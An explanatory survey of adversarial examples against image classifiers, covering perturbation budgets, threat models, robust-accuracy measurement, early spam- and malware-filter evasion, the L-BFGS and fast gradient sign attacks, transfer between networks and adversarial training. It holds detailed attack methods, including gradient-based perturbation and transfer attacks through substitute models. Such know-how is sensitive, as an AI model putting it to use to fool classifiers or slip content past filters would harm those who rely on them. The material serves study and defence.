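# Adversarial examples and the robustness of image classifiers

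## Image classifiers, perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject concerns images. A classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixel values differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. A classifier's robustness is the extent to which its labels stay correct under such changes.

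The obvious reason to study adversarial examples is security, since an attacker may want a filter to pass spam or a car's vision system to misread a road sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds a reason that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so it can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for the failure might reveal the difference. The paper also points to the gap between models and human vision, since small perturbations can reduce a model that rivals people on ordinary images to random guessing.

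### Scores, loss and two gradients

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns one score for each class; the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes these networks as chains of simpler functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function.

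Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this over many images. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input.

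Carried all the way back, the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the input: one number per pixel value, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. With θ for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and η and α for small step sizes, the two uses look like this:

- training: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)
- attack: x ← x + α ∇x L(θ, x, y)

An attack keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one step, using only the sign of each entry in the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns the image to the allowed region after each one.

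### Norms and budgets

The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts δ as a successful attack on an image x with true label y when δ lies in an allowed set, Δ, and the highest score of the classifier's output f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y. Researchers choose Δ so that every image it permits should keep its true label, because a classifier that changes its label when the object itself has changed has not made a mistake.

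The allowed set is nearly always a limit on the size of δ, and size needs a definition. Two are in common use:

- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|
- the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed under the chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

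Three datasets recur throughout the field. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28×28 = 784 pixel values. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 76 of the 255 levels, which is tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck, and its usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The standard form of ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are those set by Croce and colleagues for RobustBench, their public leaderboard of robust models.

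It helps to work one case through. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each value may move by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. (A value close to 0 or 255 can take the full step in one direction only, since it must stay on the scale.) If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74,

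more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Yet the ℓ2 budget also permits things that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. An attacker with 0.5 to spend could move about 254 of the values by 8 levels each and leave the others alone, or could move a single value by 127 levels, half the scale. Neither budget contains the other, and a claim of robustness means little until it comes with a norm, a number and a pixel scale. Image size matters too: on an ImageNet photograph of 224×224 pixels, the tighter limit of 4/255 per value still allows an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

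Some work instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which Serban and colleagues give as the original definition of an adversarial example. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) regard the insistence on minimal changes as a misconception when the aim is to test security, because an attacker who may alter an image by up to ε has no reason to stop once the label flips and will push for a confident error. The smallest perturbation is still a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but a fixed budget is more natural for comparing defences.

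### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, the claims made for a defence are often impossible to refute by experiment. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count against the defence. For example, if researchers claim that a defence is robust to ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, a larger adversarial change may be interesting, but it does not break the defence.

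On goals, the main distinction is between an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, and a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The second is harder, and every success at it is also a success at the first. (Older security papers sometimes use "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs or users, whatever the resulting error.)

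A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can usually submit images and see either the full list of scores or only the top label, a difference that matters a good deal in practice. Black-box attackers can estimate a gradient from many queries. They can also train a substitute model and attack that, relying on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that earlier papers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different assumptions.

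Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

Attackers outside the laboratory are not restricted to small pixel changes. As Serban and colleagues point out, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but argue that a model which fails against tiny, precisely defined changes will almost certainly fail against the less restricted ones a real attacker could make. That seems right, but a model that passes the small-norm test may still fail when an image is rotated or its colours are changed.

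### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. An image counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation causes a wrong label. The allowed set includes leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

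Nobody can compute robustness exactly by testing every permitted image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels up or down gives most pixel values 17 possible settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image can have as many as 17^3,072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

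Testers measure robustness by running an attack and counting the correctly labeled images on which it fails. Suppose a model correctly labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 3,000 of those 9,000. The attack fails on the other 6,000, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Anyone can confirm the 3,000 errors by feeding the altered images to the model, but the other 6,000 images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. If a second attack finds adversarial examples for 500 of them, the figure drops to 55%. Further attacks can lower the figure but not raise it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

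Different attacks can give very different upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy. For one adversarially trained MNIST model (one whose training used adversarial examples), the attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gave a bound more than 22 percentage points below the one from PGD. The top CIFAR-10 model on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under the leaderboard's standard suite of attacks, and an additional attack lowered the robust accuracy only to 66.56%. Agreement between strong, dissimilar attacks is good evidence, but not proof, that the bound is close to the true robust accuracy. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

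Accuracy at a single ε also doesn't show how a model behaves at other values of ε. Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, which can show that the classifier with higher accuracy on clean images loses its accuracy sooner under attack. The curve can also be used to check the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing one class. High measured accuracy at this budget therefore means the attack is broken.

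Clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy because making a model more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary clean accuracy than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

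### Evasion attacks before deep learning

Biggio and Roli argue that attacks on machine learning were at least ten years old by 2014, although many accounts start the subject that year with the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues on deep networks. The early targets were spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. Spammers were already inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation.

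In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested whether adding words typical of legitimate mail could get spam past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on about half a million labelled Hotmail messages. With no feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either kind. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. When the attacker could send test messages, 30 typical words were enough. This second setting would now be called a black-box attack with queries. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

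These filters were linear, so each word raised or lowered the score by a fixed amount. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) showed that non-linear classifiers, which some researchers had hoped would hold up better, could also be evaded. Its algorithm starts from a malicious file and takes gradient steps that lower the classifier's score for maliciousness. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the algorithm moves the file back to the edge of the allowed region.

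Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period. An attacker who knew only the type of classifier and trained a substitute on 100 samples did almost as well. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack succeeded far more often, which showed that the first measurement was only a loose upper bound on the networks' robustness.

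In the same paper, a linear classifier mistakes an altered MNIST "3" for a "7", although the image only weakly resembles a 7. The limit on the total change was 5,000 grey levels, or a little over 6 per pixel on average. Szegedy and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks independently and for a different purpose. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's label would require visible changes to the object or its background.

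## The first adversarial examples: Szegedy and colleagues, 2013–2014

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and six co-authors posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which brought evasion attacks to deep networks. They reported that for every image they tried, they could find a nearly identical one that the network mislabelled. They last revised the paper in February 2014, so the literature cites it under either year. Goodfellow (2018), one of the co-authors, recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. The term then meant a real image with a small perturbation. By 2018 he preferred a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it doesn't resemble a real image or doesn't succeed. The International Conference on Learning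 Representations (ICLR, 2024) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

### What a good test score seemed to guarantee

According to Szegedy and colleagues, the usual argument for deep networks was that many non-linear layers let a model generalise to images far from any in its training set. For example, the model can correctly label a familiar object seen from a new angle, even though the image may share almost no pixel values with any training image. This argument assumes that the model also handles the easier case of images very close to its training images. For a training image x and a small enough radius ε, the model should assign a high probability to the correct class for every image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. The assumption is natural because a tiny change to a photograph does not alter what it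 shows.

High test accuracy does not verify the assumption that a model gives nearly identical images the same label. The photographs in a test set are not near copies of the training ones, and even two photographs of the same dog are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. A model can label both correctly and still mislabel images very close to each. Computer-vision researchers nevertheless relied on something like this assumption. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, recall a growing belief that the Euclidean distance between two images' features (the values a network computes in its inner layers) approximated how different the images look to a person.

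Szegedy and colleagues also questioned a common way of interpreting those features. Researchers would pick one unit, a single number in a layer's output, and look for what the images that gave it the highest values had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions (random weighted sums of all the units in a layer), and the resulting sets of images looked just as coherent. They concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, not its separate units. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was unconvinced by the apparent coherence in either case. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, he pointed out that people find themes even in lists of random words, and asked how much meaning they would read into images picked at random.

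### The L-BFGS attack

Take an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong class, l. The attack looks for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

This is a targeted attack. The requirement that x + r stay in [0, 1]^m, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel value within the valid range. The attack has no budget ε because it minimises the size of the change.

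The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward to work with. A label jumps from one class to another, so it gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a loss, which changes smoothly:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss term falls as the network's probability for the target class l rises. The term c|r| penalises the size of the perturbation, and the constant c sets the weight of that penalty. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, so the label stays correct. If c is close to zero, the solution makes the network confident in l but uses a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces l.

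The paper describes this line search as a search for the minimum c. This must be a slip, because c multiplies |r|, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces an adversarial example. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) correctly describe it as a search for the c that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. They also replace |r| with the squared ℓ2 length.

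For each value of c, the attack runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses a short record of recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves, so it can take better steps than plain gradient descent. If the loss were convex in the image, this procedure would find the smallest perturbation. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the attack may find a larger perturbation than necessary. The distortions reported in the paper are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the nearest image with the target label, and the networks may have been more fragile than those distortions imply.

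### Ostriches and digits

The best-known results concern AlexNet, the network whose performance on ImageNet in 2012 made deep learning popular in computer vision. Szegedy and colleagues altered a varied, randomly chosen set of photographs, and AlexNet labelled every altered version an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 levels, and the paper's figures magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible. The attack also worked on a car detector built on a much larger network, which had learned its features from about ten million unlabelled YouTube images.

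On MNIST the paper measures distortion as a root mean square, √(Σ rᵢ² / 784), which is the ℓ2 length divided by 28. Networks with two hidden layers fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion near 0.06, or about 1.7 in ℓ2. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left 51% accuracy, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

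A length of 1.7 is not negligible on MNIST, however. Excluding the 1s, the closest pair of digits from different classes that Goodfellow found was a 4 and a 9, only 2.83 apart in ℓ2. The evidence that a person cannot see the change comes mainly from photographs such as those in ImageNet.

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. Fooling one trained with light weight decay (a penalty on large weights) took an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the deeper networks. Very strong weight decay raised the figure to 0.14, but that classifier mislabelled 21% of its unaltered training images, compared with 7% with light weight decay. A classifier therefore did not have to be deep to have this weakness, which soon became an argument against the paper's own explanation.

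### Do the examples fool other networks?

A perturbation fitted to one network might depend on accidents of that network's training, such as its random starting weights or its sample of images. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one network on others. Biggio and Roli claim that the 2013 evasion paper reported the first experiment of this kind, but its substitute models used the same learning algorithm as their targets. Szegedy and colleagues varied both the network's design and the training data.

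Szegedy and colleagues began with networks that had all learned from the same 60,000 MNIST images. Adversarial examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network with 100 units per layer, and examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of 6.6% in the larger one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors. Some other error rates in this comparison are weaker evidence that the examples transfer between models. For instance, a linear classifier with very strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but its error rate was the same on unaltered images.

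A harder test split the training images into two halves of 30,000. Two networks learned from the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and one with 123 and 456. Another 100–100 network learned from the second half. All three mislabelled about 2% of the unaltered test images. The table gives their error rates on altered test images. The figure before the arrow is for the smallest perturbations that the attack found (a root mean square near 0.06), and the figure after it is for the same perturbations scaled up to 0.1.

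| Test images altered for | Errors of 100–100, first half | Errors of 123–456, first half | Errors of 100–100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–100, first half | 100% → 100% | 26.2% → 98% | 5.9% → 43% |
| 123–456, first half | 6.25% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 5.1% → 22% |
| 100–100, second half | 8.2% → 27% | 8.2% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Gaussian noise of equal size | 2.2% → 2.6% | 2.6% → 2.8% | 2.4% → 2.7% |

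Most of the examples did not transfer at the smaller perturbation size. The highest of the six transfer rates, by far, was 26.2%, and the same pair of networks gave only 6.25% in the other direction. Between networks with no training images in common, the error rate was 5% to 8%, compared with about 2.5% for noise.

The enlarged perturbations transferred far better. Those made for the 100–100 network caused error rates of 98% in the 123–456 network and 43% in the network trained on the other half of the data, while noise caused error rates below 3%. The likely reason is that the smallest perturbation moves an image only just across the decision boundary of the network it was made for. If another network's boundary lies slightly further out, that network still classifies the image correctly, but a larger perturbation in the same direction crosses both boundaries. An attacker who relies on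 transfer therefore has good reason to use perturbations larger than the minimum.

These results rule out the idea that adversarial examples arise only because an individual network overfits its own training images. Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why separately trained networks share a weakness, but later work suggests that it is because they learn some of the same features.

### How far each layer can stretch a change

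Szegedy and colleagues also tried to measure instability from the weights alone, without running an attack. They used the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can stretch distances. A layer φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every input x and every change r,

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

With L = 3, for example, a change of length 1 at the layer's input can produce a change of length at most 3 at its output.

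For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. AlexNet also sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, but neither step can push two outputs further apart, so only the weights can lengthen a change. Since each layer's output is the next layer's input, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the constant for the whole network.

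The paper's bounds for AlexNet's eight layers of weights are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

so a change of length 0.001 in the image could, as far as this bound goes, move the list of scores by a distance of almost 800.

A bound of this kind can yield a guarantee. Suppose that the correct class leads every other class by a score of at least g. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the lead over any one rival shrinks by at most √2 × d, so the label cannot change as long as

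‖r‖₂ < g / (√2 × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 10. If L were 1, the image would be safe against every perturbation with an ℓ2 length up to about 7.1, which would cover the usual ImageNet budget of about 6.1. With L = 793,000, the guarantee ends at about 0.000009. Changing a single pixel value by one level has a length of 0.0039, over 400 times larger.

A small bound thus rules out adversarial examples within a known distance, but a large one does not prove that any exist. The product assumes that the change leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first such bound and estimate how far it can exceed the true constant. In an idealised network where each layer has one dominant direction, unrelated to that of the next, the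 product is too large by a factor of about π for each step between layers, or nearly 100 for five layers of weights. A method that allows for this misalignment lowered their bound for AlexNet by a factor of between six and seven. They also prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network of two layers.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed an upper bound on the ratio of output change to input change for the convolutional part of AlexNet. The bound was about 1,000 times higher than the largest ratio they could find numerically, which was itself about 1,000 times higher than the ratio on actual ImageNet images. Their measure squares the lengths, so each gap is a factor of roughly 30 in ordinary distance.

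Shalizi objected, more basically, that the Lipschitz constant is a global property, not a local one. It covers every possible input, including patterns of static that no camera would produce, whereas adversarial examples concern the surroundings of real images. This objection seems right. AlexNet was certainly vulnerable, but the evidence for that is the altered images it classified as ostriches, not the figure of 793,000. The bound has been more useful as a guarantee, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the product of spectral norms as an upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

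### Pockets and rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues offered a tentative explanation for why a network can do so well on the test set even though it fails at a point next to almost every image. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that have extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that are also dense, so one lies close to virtually every image.

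Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, however close, yet a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is rational with probability zero. A classifier that failed only on such a set would have perfect test accuracy, and only a deliberate search would expose its failures. The experimental results fit this comparison, since the search always succeeded and random noise of the same size did almost no harm.

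The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be exact, because a network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values. A wrong class that scores highest at one point also scores highest throughout some small region around it. The pockets must therefore have some volume, unlike the set of rational numbers. In Shalizi's reading group, Martin Azizyan observed that errors on a dense set need not affect a classifier's average error. Shalizi agreed but doubted that anyone could prove such a set existed. David Choi suggested more simply that most images may be near some decision boundary anyway, because in a space with very many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its surface.

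Transfer is harder to reconcile with the pockets. If they were irregularities scattered through the input space, there would be no obvious reason for two networks trained on separate images to have them in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Within a year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected explanations based on extreme non-linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause them.

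### The first attempt at adversarial training

Computer-vision researchers already trained networks on altered copies of their images, but they drew the alterations from a fixed distribution, regardless of which images the model got wrong. Szegedy and colleagues proposed searching for alterations that made the model misclassify images, and training on those. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on MNIST, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary images and repeatedly replacing part of the pool with examples made for the current version of the network.

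The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is at least 40 fewer errors than with weight decay, but only about ten fewer than with dropout, a difference that chance could easily produce. The method helped only when Szegedy and colleagues attacked each layer's output separately and used the perturbed outputs to train the layers above. Perturbing the higher layers seemed more useful than changing the image itself.

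These error rates are all for unaltered images, so they suggest that adversarial examples helped the network generalise but do not show that it became harder to attack. Shalizi wondered whether the training was "just shifting around the adversarial examples". More extensive experiments would have been slow, because each new example required a full L-BFGS optimisation during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this slowness as part of the reason nobody had yet shown that the procedure beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

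## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method, 2014–2015

At the end of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a linear explanation to replace the one based on pockets. It relies on the fact that a linear function of many inputs can change a great deal when each input changes only a little. From this they derived an attack that needs only one gradient, which is little enough computation to use the attack throughout training. The explanation has had a more mixed reception than the attack.

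### How small changes add up

The argument starts from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the scale, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel value changes by less than that. Now take a linear score wᵀx, which multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation η changes it to

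wᵀ(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη

If no input value may change by more than ε, the attacker can increase the score most by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. This perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). Each change increases the score, and the total increase is wᵀη = εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the mean absolute weight. The increase grows with n, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

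For an MNIST digit n is 784. Suppose that every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and that ε is 0.25. The shift is

0.25 × 0.02 × 784 ≈ 3.9

If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.02 × √784 = 0.14, smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. Suppose a two-class logistic classifier gives the correct class a probability of 95%. A typical random shift against the correct class lowers that probability to 94%, while the aligned shift lowers it to 27%. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise did so little harm. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", since the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the image contains much stronger signals.

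The precision argument covers only changes of less than one grey level, but a change of 0.25 is about 64 levels. For MNIST, the paper relies instead on the digits being nearly black and white, so people can still read them easily after such a change.

### From a linear score to a one-step attack

Designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even with the older sigmoid units, whose response flattens at both ends, designers try to stay in the nearly linear middle range. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that a perturbation designed for a linear model would also fool a deep network.

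To construct one, they approximate the loss J near the image by a straight line:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ηᵀ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Only the last term depends on η, and it is a linear score whose weights are the entries of the gradient. The best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is therefore the same as before, with the gradient in place of w:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one pass of backpropagation, while the earlier L-BFGS attack solves a series of optimisation problems for each image.

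For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. A logistic classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.25. On the full ten-digit task at the same ε, a softmax classifier (the version of logistic regression for several classes) had an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error at ε = 0.1, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. That budget is not comparable with the usual 8/255, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

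The paper's ImageNet demonstration fits the precision argument best. In it, a step no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changes the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gives to a photograph of a panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are close to linear. They also plotted a maxout network's ten class scores while moving an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. The scores traced visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets of input space. However, the plot shows only one image.

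### Adversarial training compared with weight decay

Logistic regression is simple enough to write down exactly what training on FGSM examples does. With labels y of 1 or −1, the ordinary loss is ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The quantity y(wᵀx + b), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image points along −yw, so FGSM subtracts εy·sign(w) from the image. This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the adversarial loss is

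ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))

(The paper prints the formula with y multiplying the ε‖w‖₁ term as well, which gives the wrong sign when y is −1.)

L1 weight decay is a standard technique that also penalises ‖w‖₁, but it adds the penalty outside the loss:

ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

The position matters because ζ flattens towards zero as the margin grows. With ε‖w‖₁ = 3.92, as in the example above, the attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06 for an image with a margin of 2, but adds only about 0.002 for an image with a margin of 10. With λ = ε, weight decay adds 3.92 in both cases, so it keeps penalising the weights even when the classifier is confident enough to withstand the attack.

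Weight decay overestimates the damage from a perturbation even more when there are many classes, because no single perturbation can align with every class's weights at once. In experiments on MNIST, adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25. But L1 weight decay on the first layer, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, kept training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

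In deep networks, adversarial training is closer to penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image than to penalizing the weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that for small ε, training on equal parts of clean and FGSM examples amounts to adding (ε/2)‖∇ₓJ‖₁ to the loss. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with FGSM examples and networks trained with the gradient penalty had nearly the same accuracy and vulnerability.

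### The first practical adversarial training

A linear model cannot be flat around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A network with a hidden layer can, if it has enough units, but ordinary training does nothing to favour such a solution. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of two losses:

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

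They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and did not try other values. The training program recomputes the perturbations from the current weights, so the network always trains against attacks on its latest version.

On clean MNIST images, adversarial training lowered the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, and with the length of training chosen by the error on attacked validation images, four of five runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result for the version of MNIST in which a model may not use the layout of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. The drop from 1.14% is more convincing than the one from 0.94%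 to 0.84%, which is a difference of ten images out of 10,000, when the five runs of the larger network differed by as many as six.

The effect on robustness was much larger. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%.

The paper also reports that adversarial examples made for the original network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained one, which suggests that the 17.9% figure understated its vulnerability. An attacker without access to the trained network therefore did slightly more damage than one who used its gradient. Since a white-box attacker could also use the original network's examples, FGSM must have missed some of the trained network's weak points. Madry and colleagues later confirmed that attacks with many steps still fool networks trained this way.

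Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbing the hidden layers, which had worked best for Szegedy and colleagues. But in networks whose hidden values have no upper limit, those values became so large that the perturbation was small by comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input.

### Tests of rival explanations

In 2014, there were several other plausible explanations for adversarial examples. Networks might have been vulnerable because they had never seen noisy images, or because each had its own quirks that averaging several networks would remove. A network that also learned what digits look like might have recognised that an altered image was not a normal digit. The table gives error rates on MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

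| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Trained with every pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
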